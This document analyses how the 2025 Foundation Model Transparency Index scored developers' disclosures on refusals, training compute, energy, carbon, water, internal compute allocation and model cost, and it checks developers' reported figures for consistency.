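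In 2023, scorers agreed on 85.2 per cent of decisions and initially awarded about 36 per cent of the points, so the same calculation gives roughly 0.68. Agreement therefore improved even after the correction, perhaps because the new notes are more specific.

Kappa measures whether two members of the same team read the notes the same way. It cannot detect a false answer or a mistake that both scorers made. The scorers disagreed between ten and eleven times per developer on average, so the two-point gap between Google (41) and Amazon (39) could easily have been reversed.

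### Six ways for a fact to be missing

A reader of the Index may fail to find a fact for at least six reasons, and the 2025 rules treat them differently.

| Reason | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives no answer | AI21 Labs on the size of its training data | 0 |
| The developer refuses and says so | Anthropic on anything it considers proprietary | 0 |
| The developer never did the work | IBM on how far its test questions overlap with its training data | 0 |
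| The practice does not apply | IBM on which customer data it trained on, since it used none | 1 |
| Somebody else holds the fact | A developer whose cloud provider will not release energy data | 1, with an explanation |
| A contract forbids disclosure | IBM on what it pays Webhose, a data supplier | Generally 1 |

Companies often explicitly declined to disclose information: Anthropic on 27 indicators, Google on 30 and Amazon on 33. If all of these refusals scored zero, they account for about half of the points each company missed. For the other missed points, the company either said nothing or gave an inadequate answer. In earlier editions, companies often left answers blank instead of stating a refusal, which was less informative. Anthropic used the same sentence all 27 times, saying that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive position.

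Tech Policy Press' *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, a commentary on an earlier stage of the project, describes the Index as giving points to companies that decline to provide data but explain why. In 2025, such explanations earned points only in special cases. Google explained in detail why it withheld its compute figures and still got zero for them. A good reason earned the point if it concerned a contract or a fact the developer did not have, and a few notes contained other exceptions. For example, a developer that gave an outsider access to its training data could withhold narrow parts of it with a justification.

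When a practice does not apply, saying so is normally a complete answer. Five of IBM's 34 upstream points came from such statements, two about customer data and three about human-generated data. These statements depend on how the developer classifies what it did. IBM lists Scale as a company it licenses data from, and the notes name Scale AI as an example of a source of *new* human-generated data. IBM's answers are consistent if it licensed data that already existed, but if Scale produced the data for IBM, the three questions about human-generated data did apply. The published report does not include the information needed to check which was the case.

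Read literally, this rule can also reward a developer for disclosing that it has no safeguards. Under the notes on safety measures added after pretraining, a developer that reports taking no such measures earns the points for listing them, matching them to risks, evaluating them and making that evaluation reproducible. It could earn the fifth and last point in this group by saying that it does nothing to prevent theft of the model. No developer actually earned more than four of the five. Awarding these points is consistent for an index of disclosure, but a reader who saw such a developer's perfect score under "mitigations" would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had strong safeguards.

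IBM gave the same answer to two consecutive indicators, and the scorers awarded the first point but withheld the second. The first indicator covers risk results from before and after safety training, and the second covers the code to reproduce them. IBM answered that it does not measure risk before safety training, because a model at that stage cannot yet follow instructions and standard tests do not suit it. The scorers explained that the notes for the first indicator excuse a developer that does not mitigate risk "in this way", whereas the notes for the second excuse only a developer that does not mitigate risk at all. But IBM does mitigate risk, through supervised fine-tuning, and had not measured the effect. IBM also said it had not measured the overlap between its test questions and its training data, and it got a zero for that indicator. A zero seems right to me for both missing measurements,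 since the developer could have done the work.

### Google's reasons for withholding FLOP figures

Google's reasons for not disclosing information varied by topic. It said that disclosing training data might help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. It also said that there is no industry standard for reporting environmental impact and that cost figures are confidential business information. Its most developed argument was about training compute, which Wan and colleagues quote at length.

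Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but objects to publishing the figure alongside the other information the Index requests. It argues that each fact might be harmless alone, but a competitor could combine the FLOP figure with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out how Google builds its models. People with bad intentions could do the same and might find security weaknesses. Google concludes that these risks outweigh the benefit of publishing.

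The arithmetic supports the first part of this argument. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these quantities can calculate the third. If Birch published its 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining and its 8 billion parameters, a rival could divide the compute by six times the parameter count and learn that Birch used 12 trillion tokens. Knowing how much data to use for a model of a given size is valuable because finding the best ratio takes expensive experiments. Even if Birch rounded its compute to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a rival could still place the number of tokens between about 11.5 and 13.5 trillion.

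But the calculation needs both the training compute and the model's size, and Google publishes neither. It satisfied none of the four indicators on basic information about the model, including the one on size. The same FLOP figure would fit a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens or one of 80 billion trained on 1.2 trillion. Rivals might estimate the size from the model's speed and price, so publishing the FLOP figure alone would still carry some risk. Even so, the argument is a reason to keep at least one of these numbers secret, and Google has not explained why it needs to withhold all of them.

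Other developers publish the combination that Google worries about. IBM discloses its FLOP figure, parameters, training tokens, architecture and main data sources, though it does not compete to build the largest models. Meta and DeepSeek are closer comparisons to Google. Meta stated that pretraining its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and how long training took. Both companies release their models' weights, so outsiders can also count the parameters.

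These examples show that a serious competitor of Google can survive publishing the scale of its training, but Google could still lose something by doing the same. A company that releases its weights has already given rivals far more than a FLOP figure would, whereas Google's business depends on keeping its best models to itself.

The security argument is harder to assess because Google does not explain how an attacker would use the number. Wan and colleagues point out that Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their models from theft, which one might expect to be more sensitive. Both companies evidently think they can describe their security measures in general terms without weakening them, and a rounded compute figure seems less useful to a thief than such a description.

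Google's reason for withholding environmental figures, the lack of a standard, is weaker still. Without a standard, companies' figures are hard to compare, but a developer can earn these points with an estimate if it describes its method. IBM, for example, multiplied its chip-hours by the chip's rated power and added 30 per cent for cooling and other overheads.

### Should an admitted gap earn a point?

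According to Wan and colleagues, a developer earns the point if it discloses that it does not have the information and names the party it depends on to provide it. The notes to individual indicators differ slightly. For energy, carbon and water, the developer must be unable to measure or estimate the figure because another party has not supplied what it needs, and it must state what it lacks and why. For data workers, the developer only needs to say that it is not aware of their conditions.

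A vague reference to suppliers is not enough. AI21 Labs, which rents its chips from several cloud companies, said in its 2025 report that its providers had sustainability and carbon-offset programmes, and linked to web pages about them. It did not say which figures it lacked or why. Wan and colleagues count it among the ten developers that disclosed none of the key environmental information.

There is a good case for the rule, which addresses EleutherAI's objection about smaller companies that rent their chips and gives developers a reason to be candid. If an honest "we don't know" earned the same zero as silence, a company would gain nothing by writing it down. A good statement of unavailable information also shows the public where to look next. If several developers name the same cloud provider as the holder of their energy data, journalists, customers and regulators know which company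 to press.

The main drawback is that a score of 1 no longer means that the fact is public. In the earlier editions, a developer could already earn a point by saying "we do not do this", but then there was no further fact to find. Under the new rule, a developer can earn a point even when somebody has the energy figure and the public does not.

Developers also have an incentive not to ask their suppliers for the energy figure, because they can then truthfully say that they do not have it. The index limits this excuse by requiring that they also be unable to estimate the figure. A company that rents chips knows how many hours it paid for, and manufacturers publish the power ratings, so it could usually estimate its energy use roughly. Water use is harder to estimate because it depends on how a particular data centre cools its machines. The note on data workers has no requirement about estimates,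 so a developer can earn that point by not asking.

Contractual bars on disclosure are more troubling. The developer knows the fact but has agreed with someone else not to reveal it, which for the reader is the same as a refusal. Sometimes the supplier insists on secrecy and the developer has little choice. But a large developer can often negotiate its contracts, and one that wants secrecy could ask for a confidentiality clause and still get the point. The notes on licensed data allow this regardless of who wanted the clause. In IBM's case, the bar covered one of four suppliers. For the other three, IBM said that it paid a licence fee but not how much.

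The Webhose contract is the only case in IBM's 2025 upstream answers where a missing fact helped earn a point. IBM owns the cluster it trained on, and it gave actual figures for energy, carbon and water. Writer, like IBM, satisfied every compute indicator, and Wan and colleagues report that it disclosed its energy and water usage.

The effect is much clearer in the questions about how people use the models. IBM and Writer sell to businesses that run the models themselves, and both say they lack key information about how much those businesses use the models and for what. Writer still satisfied all five indicators on usage data, and IBM satisfied four. One of the five is the amount of usage. Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on it, so Writer probably earned that point by saying that its customers hold the numbers.

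Anthropic satisfied three of the five indicators in this part of the Index, fewer than Writer or IBM. Yet Wan and colleagues call it a leader in transparency about usage, and it has told the public more than any other developer about what people do with its model. It has published an analysis of a million conversations with the model, Claude, and further research on the economic tasks people use it for. Each score may be correct under the rules, but together the scores are a poor guide to where a researcher would find data.

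Wan and colleagues seem to have misread one of their own Index's scores. They write that Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclose evaluations of how well their safety measures work, but IBM earned its point on that indicator by explaining why it had not compared risk before and after safety training. The researchers apparently took a score of 1 to mean that the company had published a result, and other users of the scores are likely to make the same mistake.

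I think the researchers were right to stop treating honest ignorance as secrecy, but awarding a single point for it is clumsy. They could give these answers a separate code, so that a table showed "not available to the developer" instead of a 1. Developers would still get credit for candour, and readers could count published facts without opening every report. This would complicate the total score, the same problem that ruled out a "not applicable" option in 2024.

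## The 2025 questions on training compute

Nine indicators in the 2025 edition concern compute. Eight cover how much compute a developer used, on which chips, for how long, from which provider, and with what effect on the environment. The ninth covers how a developer divides its compute among its teams. The researchers split the earlier editions' single question on the amount of compute into two, one for the final training run and one for the total including experiments. They also added a question on water.

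### What earns each point

The notes in Stanford CRFM's report on IBM give the full criterion for each question. Developers need to give each quantity to only one significant figure, and they may estimate the amounts if they describe their method.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Who met it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, final training run | Usually FLOP, covering every training stage | IBM, Writer |
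| Compute including research | Usually FLOP, adding the experiments that led to the final run | IBM, Writer |
| Duration | Calendar time in weeks, days or hours, and also chip-hours with the type of chip | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Hardware | Number and type of the main chips used for this particular model | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Provider | Name of the cloud company, national supercomputer or developer's own cluster | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer, xAI |
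| Energy | Usually megawatt-hours, making clear which runs the figure includes | IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions | Usually tons of carbon dioxide, matching the energy figure | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Clean water | Usually megalitres, making clear which runs the figure includes | IBM, Writer |

For energy, carbon and water, a statement of unavailable information also earns the point, though neither IBM nor Writer relied on one.

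Developers must now answer the duration question with both chip-hours and calendar time, because neither figure alone shows both how long training took and how much hardware was running.

### Two developers earned most of the points

The average score across all nine compute indicators was 26 per cent. IBM and Writer scored 100 per cent, and DeepSeek came third with 44 per cent. AI21 Labs and Meta scored 22 per cent, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI scored 11 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

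The 13 developers earned 30 of a possible 117 points, 18 of which went to IBM and Writer. The other 11 averaged 12 per cent, and most of their points came from the provider question, the only one that more than half of the 13 developers answered. On the remaining questions, these 11 earned five of a possible 88 points. DeepSeek earned three of the five, AI21 Labs earned one for its hardware, and Meta earned one for its carbon emissions.

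Nine developers named a provider and nine scored above zero on compute, so Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI, which scored one point each, must have earned it for naming a provider. Readers learn little from this about Google and Amazon, whose answers were predictable because they run two of the largest cloud businesses. OpenAI earned the equivalent point in 2023 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose little about compute because the enormous sums spent on computing infrastructure lead them to treat it as a competitive advantage. They also point out that such pressures cannot explain why some developers score zero and others 100 per cent. The type of customer may explain part of the difference. Across all upstream indicators, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the others, according to Bommasani and colleagues.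 The ratio for compute alone is similar, but it depends entirely on IBM and Writer. The other two, AI21 Labs and Amazon, earned three compute points between them.

### Checking one estimate against the other

Outsiders can estimate training compute from a developer's chip-hours or from the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. In a "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token, so the formula counts them all. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active ones, and the formula should count only those. Writer's Palmyra X5 has 456 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer multiplies 6 by 50 billion and by 4 trillion tokens to get 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 456 billion parameters would have made the estimate about nine times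 as high.

A developer that publishes its chip-hours, parameters and tokens gives outsiders enough to run both methods and compare them. Setting the two estimates equal and solving for utilisation gives

U = (6 × P × D) / (chip-hours × 3,600 × H)

where P is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and H the chip's peak speed in operations per second. A result above 1 is impossible, and results much above 0.5 are unusual. The table applies this to four models, using the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Meta's flagship, Llama 4, consists of two models called Scout and Maverick, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives separate figures for each.

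| Model | Chip-hours | 6 × P × D | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.0 8B | 832,102 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 19% |
| Meta Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 2.2 × 10^24 | 26% |
| Writer Palmyra X5 | 340,000 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 99% |

IBM measured 6.8 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour, or 189 trillion per second, and multiplied this by its chip-hours to get 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP. This total is within 2 per cent of the estimate based on the model's size and training data.

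Writer's figures are very hard to believe, because its chips would have had to run at 99 per cent of their peak for four weeks. Some of the chips might also have been slower than the table assumes. Under hardware Writer lists 512 H100s, but under duration it describes 512 chips of two types, A100s and H100s. If half were A100s, the cluster could have performed only about 8 × 10^23 operations in the stated time, even at peak speed. The H100 is roughly twice as fast in eight-bit arithmetic, a less precise mode that some developers use for training. Writer's figures would be possible if it used only H100s in that mode, but it does not say that it did. Its chip-hours match 512 chips running for four weeks, so the mistake is more likely to be in the number of tokens or active parameters, or in the length of the run.

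IBM's figures have a smaller inconsistency. The company reports training for 120 days on 768 chips, which would come to 2.2 million chip-hours if the chips had run throughout, but it reports only 832,102 chip-hours, or about 45 days of continuous use. Perhaps the run stopped for long periods, or other projects shared the chips. All of these answers earned full points because the notes still do not require a developer's figures to agree.

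### Meta's 7.38 million chip-hours

Meta gave almost the same answer to four questions in a row, saying that pretraining used 7.38 million hours on H100 chips. It got zero for all four. According to Stanford CRFM's report, it lost the points on both compute questions because the figure was not in FLOP, on duration because it gave chip-hours but no calendar time, and on hardware because it did not give the number of chips.

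An outsider can make a rough conversion. With a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent,

7.38 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

But 40 per cent is a guess. Meta also published the number of active parameters (17 billion in both models) and the approximate number of training tokens (40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick). From these figures, the model formula gives 4.1 × 10^24 for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick, a total of 6.3 × 10^24. The first estimate is about 1.7 times this total.

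The second estimate is probably closer, since it does not depend on a guess about utilisation. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for IBM's chip-hours, for example, would give 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what IBM calculated from its measured throughput.

The 7.38 million hours are also the total for two models. Even at 40 per cent utilisation, Scout would have used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and Maverick about 3 × 10^24. A reader who took the total for a single model could wrongly conclude that Meta had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

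The number of chips and the length of training remain unknown. Ten thousand chips would have needed about 31 days to reach 7.38 million chip-hours, and 100,000 chips about three days. These are very different engineering projects, and the actual figures would help readers judge how large a cluster Meta can operate or how quickly it could train another model.

The zeros for compute are defensible. Meta knows how many operations per second its chips achieved, so it could have produced a good FLOP figure with one multiplication, whereas outsiders have to guess. Its figure also covers only pretraining, and the criterion requires all training stages. Still, Meta told the public the scale of its training to within a factor of about two, and OpenAI told it nothing. Both score zero on the question. (Developers that release weights do not all go as far as Meta. Alibaba also released its weights, and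 its only compute point was for naming a provider.)

The scorers graded energy more harshly. Meta reported that each chip draws 700 watts, and they rejected this because watts measure power rather than energy. But Meta had also reported 7.38 million chip-hours, and multiplying the two figures gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours. Meta did earn the point for carbon emissions, which it reported as 1,999 tons. Dividing the emissions by the energy gives 0.387 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for each of the two models, so Meta almost certainly had an energy figure when it calculated the emissions.

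### What AI21 Labs no longer gave

In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training Jurassic-2 took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570 and 760 megawatt-hours of energy. It also reported training the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024). Dividing the FLOP by six times the number of tokens suggests a dense model of about 83 billion parameters.

The 2025 edition scored a newer AI21 model, Jamba 1.6. The company did not disclose the model's compute or training time, but it said it had used about 1,500 processors, about 60 per cent from Nvidia (A100s and H100s) and 40 per cent from Google (TPU v4s). Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* shows that this disclosure earned the hardware point.

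This information is not enough to calculate the total training compute. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of about 275 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, all 900 Nvidia chips were A100s, and training took 30 days, the total would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the Nvidia chips were all H100s and training took 90 days, the total would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven times as much. The report contains no evidence for choosing between these estimates.

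The model formula does not help either, because AI21 Labs disclosed the number of active parameters in the larger version of Jamba (94 billion) but not the number of tokens it trained the model on. Either the token count or the chip-hours for each type of chip would have been enough for a reasonable estimate.

So AI21 Labs met the hardware criterion but gave less information about scale than Meta, which failed it. A chip count helps check other figures and gives some indication of a company's resources, but by itself it is a poor substitute for the amount of computation.

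Wan and colleagues treat the missing compute and energy figures as a direct step backwards. AI21 Labs stopped providing a kind of figure it had produced a year earlier, although it did not withdraw anything it had published, since the two editions scored different models. It had estimated its energy use in 2024, so relying on outside cloud companies cannot by itself explain why it gave no estimate for Jamba.

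### Deciding which computation to count

For the first compute question, the note requires developers to include computation from every stage of training the final model, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. For the second, they must also include experiments that contributed to the final run, such as tests of different training settings.

The example answers to both questions cite the Frontier Model Forum's method. The method is sensible for the final run but fits the second question less well, because it leaves out discarded versions, which are a large part of what that question is meant to capture. A developer that followed the example literally could underreport its compute.

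The European Commission also exempts some experiments, but the recitals of the EU AI Act list generating synthetic data, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, as activities that count toward training compute. Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. The Index's notes on compute do not mention generating it.

Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters wrote one trillion of the 12 trillion training tokens used by Birch, the imaginary developer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there are no corrections to work out, so writing these trillion tokens adds 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12), or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose also that Birch's experiments and abandoned run achieved half of peak speed.

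| What Birch counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| All training stages | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| All stages and the synthetic data | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| All of that, plus experiments and the abandoned run | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The largest total is about 2.4 times the smallest, and a developer could honestly report any of the four for the same project. Fine-tuning hardly changes the result here, but the effect would be larger for a developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

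Real answers differ in similar ways. Writer calculated the compute for its final run from the 4 trillion tokens it used in pretraining. It also fine-tuned the model on 80 billion tokens, which would add about 2 per cent by the same formula. IBM does not specify which stages its 832,102 chip-hours cover, but the figure closely matches pretraining alone, which suggests that the later stages are either missing or very small. IBM also used five models to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention that work in its compute answer.

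Meta's case could involve much larger amounts. Meta trained Scout and Maverick partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, in this case Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters. If it had processed only a tenth of the 62 trillion tokens that the two smaller models trained on, producing its outputs would have taken 2 × (288 × 10^9) × (6.2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than half of the smaller models' own training compute by the model formula, and it excludes the compute used to train Behemoth. Meta does not say how many tokens Behemoth processed or whether the 7.38 million hours include this work.

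The totals that include research are even harder to compare. IBM reports 5.30 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times its final run, but this total covers the whole Granite 3.0 family because most experiments benefited several models. It therefore includes the final runs of models other than the one in IBM's first answer. Writer reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times its final run, and says it added up logged experiments, including runs it stopped early.

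Writer's larger figure is also hard to reconcile with its other answers. An H100 running at peak speed would take about 8.4 million hours to perform 3 × 10^25 operations. At $2.25 an hour, the rate IBM assumes for such chips, that would cost about $19 million, but Writer says the entire model cost $7 million to $8 million. Writer may have paid a lower rate, but it is unlikely to have paid less than half as much, and its chips could not have run at peak speed throughout, so the work would have taken more hours.

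### Energy, carbon and water

The three developers that disclosed anything about their environmental impact mostly gave estimates derived from chip-hours.

IBM, for example, calculated its training energy by multiplying chip-hours by rated power and adding 30 per cent for overheads, which gave 757 megawatt-hours. It multiplied that figure by the average carbon intensity of the US grid to get 295 tons of carbon dioxide. For water, it multiplied the energy by the litres per kilowatt-hour measured at its own data centre in April 2025. IBM's answers on compute, duration, energy, carbon and water therefore all depend on the recorded chip-hours, and an error or a missing stage of training in that number would affect all five.

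Writer followed the same steps with different assumptions.

| | IBM Granite 3.0 8B | Writer Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 832,102 | 340,000 |
| Power per chip, with overheads | 0.91 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Energy | 757 MWh | 140 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide per kWh | 0.39 kg | 0.39 kg |
| Carbon dioxide | 295 tons | 55 tons |
| Water per kWh | 2.83 litres | 0.2 litres |
| Clean water | 2.1 megalitres | 0.03 megalitres |

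By their own accounts, Writer performed about twice as many operations as IBM with less than a fifth of the energy. Part of the gap comes from Writer's doubtful chip-hours, and part from its assumption that each chip draws 0.4 kilowatts. Writer says this figure is for the equivalent of an A100, but it lists only H100s under hardware. At IBM's 0.91 kilowatts per chip, Writer's energy use would be about 310 megawatt-hours instead of 140.

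IBM's and Writer's figures for water use differ about 75-fold, mostly because they used different rates per kilowatt-hour. IBM measured its own site, while Writer took a value from published research and acknowledged that its result was a lower bound. Both answers earned the point, and both developers described their methods, so a careful reader can see why the figures differ. Without that context, the totals would make Writer's data centres look extraordinarily efficient.

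The developers calculate carbon emissions in nearly the same way. IBM and Writer both use the US average of 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and Meta's figures imply nearly the same rate. The carbon answers add little to the energy answers because they contain no information about the power supply where training happened. Writer noted that its total might be lower if its cloud providers used cleaner electricity, but they had not told it whether they did.

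Meta published two carbon figures. Its "location-based" total, which reflects the electricity on the grid, is 1,999 tons. Its "market-based" total is zero because Meta matches all the electricity it uses with purchases of clean and renewable energy. The scorers recorded the 1,999 tons but did not specify in their notes which accounting method developers must use, so another company could presumably report only a market-based zero and still earn the point.

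The worked example in the notes is a poor guide to estimating energy use. It assumes 3.74 × 10^21 operations per megawatt-hour, which is what an A100 would achieve if it ran constantly at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 300 watts, with nothing added for cooling. IBM, using newer chips, achieved about 7.5 × 10^20. Using the example's method, IBM would have reported about 150 megawatt-hours, a fifth of its actual estimate, and still met the same criterion.

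All three environmental questions concern the final training run. IBM reports using 7.7 million chip-hours to develop the whole Granite 3.0 family. At the same power per chip, that would take about 7,000 megawatt-hours, more than nine times the energy figure for which IBM received its point.

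## How compute and money are divided inside a developer

One developer might put most of its compute into a single large training run, while another with the same amount uses it for thousands of small experiments or for tests for dangerous behaviour. The ninth compute indicator, new in the 2025 edition, covers this division with the question "How is compute allocated across the teams building and working to release the model?" The researchers also added questions on the developer's organisation chart and the cost of the model.

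### Three developers answered, in three different ways

To earn the point for internal compute allocation, a developer must state how much compute each team involved in training the model received, to at least one significant figure. According to the notes, a developer with no clear allocation among teams should estimate the compute used over the last year. The shares in the example answer add up to only 95 per cent: 60 per cent for pretraining, 15 per cent for post-training (everything that changes the model after pretraining), 15 per cent for safety, and 5 per cent for infrastructure and reliability.

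IBM, Writer and DeepSeek earned the point. The 13 developers earned 30 compute points in total, 27 of them on the other eight compute indicators, so no other developer can have earned this one.

| Developer | What it disclosed | Basis of the split |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Data mixture 37%, hyperparameter tuning 17%, pretraining 16%, post-training 16%, miscellaneous 14% | Purpose |
| Writer | Pretraining infrastructure 40%, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning 25%, research and ablation studies 15%, red-teaming and evaluation 10%, deployment optimisation 5%, alignment and safety auditing 5% | Purpose, but the reader can work out the teams |
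| DeepSeek | Chip-hours for each part of the training of two models, V3 and R1 | Development stage |

IBM's largest category, "Data Mixture", covers how much of each kind of text to train on. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of data adjusts the model. These categories describe kinds of work and don't match the groups in IBM's organisation chart. According to Stanford CRFM's report on IBM, 26 per cent of the people building the model work under a Model Safety Director, but the compute answer has no category for safety. That group's compute could be counted under post-training or in the miscellaneous 14 per cent, or it could be close to zero.

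Writer divided its compute by purpose. Its organisation chart lists which of these purposes each group works on, so a reader can combine the chart with the compute breakdown. Stanford CRFM's report on Writer gives the headcounts.

| Group at Writer | People | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 8 | 40% |
| Machine-learning operations | 2 | 45% |
| Content analysts, who do the red-teaming and safety auditing | 4 | 15% |

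This is the only real split by team that the three answers support. It also shows that headcount is a poor guide to compute, since the two operations staff account for more compute than the eight researchers.

### DeepSeek's point for a question it did not answer

The Index's researchers took DeepSeek's answer from its published papers. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a passage about V3, the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek built its flagship, R1. Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. A later paper adds about 100,000 chip-hours for the related reasoning model R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1.

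DeepSeek earned a point on how compute is divided among teams, although the scorers' justification does not mention teams: "Compute allocation is provided for the V3 stages and for R1 as well." DeepSeek had not disclosed what its teams were. It scored zero on the organisation chart because its papers list contributors under broad headings without explaining how the company organises the work.

A split by stage would show each team's share of compute only if each stage belonged to one team and teams used compute for nothing else. But teams also run experiments, and some, such as those that test for risks, may not be responsible for any training stage. Birch, the imaginary developer, used 360,000 chip-hours on experiments and an abandoned run, and 340,000 on the final training run. Of the 360,000, its pretraining team was responsible for 250,000, its post-training team for 75,000 and its safety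 team for 35,000.

| | Final training run, by stage | All development, by team |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 94% | 81% |
| Post-training | 6% | 14% |
| Safety | No entry | 5% |

If Birch published only the left-hand column, as DeepSeek in effect did, readers would see none of the safety team's work, and the post-training team's share would look less than half its real size. DeepSeek's figures also omit the experiments that preceded V3.

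The scorers were probably influenced by the example answer, in which "pre-training" and "post-training" could refer to either stages or teams. Awarding the point was still a mistake, because the disclosure does not contain the information the indicator requires. The same passage about V3 had already helped DeepSeek earn its points for duration, hardware and compute provider.

In other respects, though, DeepSeek's answer is the most useful of the three. DeepSeek gave chip-hours for named models, which readers can add up and compare, while IBM and Writer gave percentages without saying in the same answer what they were percentages of or what period they covered. DeepSeek's figures also give a better idea of how much compute it takes to add reasoning to an existing model. Turning V3 into R1, including the work on R1-Zero, took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.788 million that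 V3 had taken.

### Organisation charts

The organisation-chart indicator requires developers to disclose the structure of the team that develops the model and the number or share of people in each part. Wan and colleagues added it so that the Index would cover the companies as well as their technology. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned the point.

The example answer describes a model team of 63 people, with 24 in safety, but the groups it lists add up to 71. The compute example leaves 5 per cent unaccounted for. These mistakes do no harm in invented examples, but in a real answer the missing 5 per cent could be a whole team's compute.

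IBM's model team has five branches.

| Branch at IBM | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Advanced language-model technologies and applications | 37% |
| Data and tools | 26% |
| Model safety | 26% |
| Model training | 5% |
| Strategy and go-to-market | 5% |

A quarter of the staff is a large share for safety, if the label means what it appears to. The answer does not describe what the safety group does, and its members could be writing policies, running tests or training the model to refuse harmful requests. These activities need very different amounts of compute, so a reader cannot estimate the missing compute share from the staffing share.

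### What did IBM's $10 million buy?

Developers earn the model-cost point by disclosing the total cost of building the model, to one significant figure, and describing their method. The example answer divides $200 million into $50 million for acquiring data, $10 million for processing it, $20 million for personnel, $80 million for research compute and $40 million for the final training run. Only IBM and Writer earned the point.

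IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good hyperparameters, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. The company Writer put its own cost at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development.

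Wan and colleagues sort IBM's and Writer's answers into data, research compute and the final training run. They read IBM's split as 40% data, 40% research compute and 20% final training run, and Writer's as 0%, 20% and 80%. They conclude that the two companies distribute their costs very differently, but that conclusion depends heavily on which category each item is put in.

The clearest case is IBM's post-training item, which Wan and colleagues count as research. Under the Index's own note on training compute, the final training run includes every stage of training the final model. If the whole item moves to the final run, IBM's split becomes 40-20-40. But part of the $2 million went to post-training experiments, which do belong under research, and IBM does not say how much. On IBM's figures, the final run's share is therefore between 20 and 40 per cent.

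The $4 million for data is doubtful too. IBM calculated its costs by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed market price of $2.25, so the $4 million appears to be for computing time, not for data itself. IBM's allocation percentages give some indication of how the chips were used. The final pretraining run took 832,102 chip-hours, which comes to $1.87 million at IBM's price. If that is the 16 per cent that IBM allocated to pretraining, each percentage point is worth about $117,000.

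| IBM's compute category | Share of compute | Implied cost | Cost IBM reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | 37% | $4.3 million | $4 million ("data processing") |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 17% | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| Pretraining | 16% | $1.9 million | $2 million |
| Post-training | 16% | $1.9 million | $2 million |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | $1.6 million | Not listed |

All four reported costs match after rounding, so IBM probably derived both answers from the same records. The calculation assumes that the 8-billion-parameter model accounted for the same share of the Granite family's total in each category, which is the rule IBM says it used for shared work. The match also suggests that "data processing" in one answer is largely the "data mixture" in the other. IBM describes its data-mixture work as experiments in its answer on total compute, so if the two do largely overlap,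 the $4 million belongs under research compute.

| Reading | Data | Research compute | Final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, as Wan and colleagues read it | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| IBM, with post-training in the final run | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| IBM, with data experiments counted as research | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| IBM, with both changes | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Writer, as Wan and colleagues read it | 0% | 20% | 80% |

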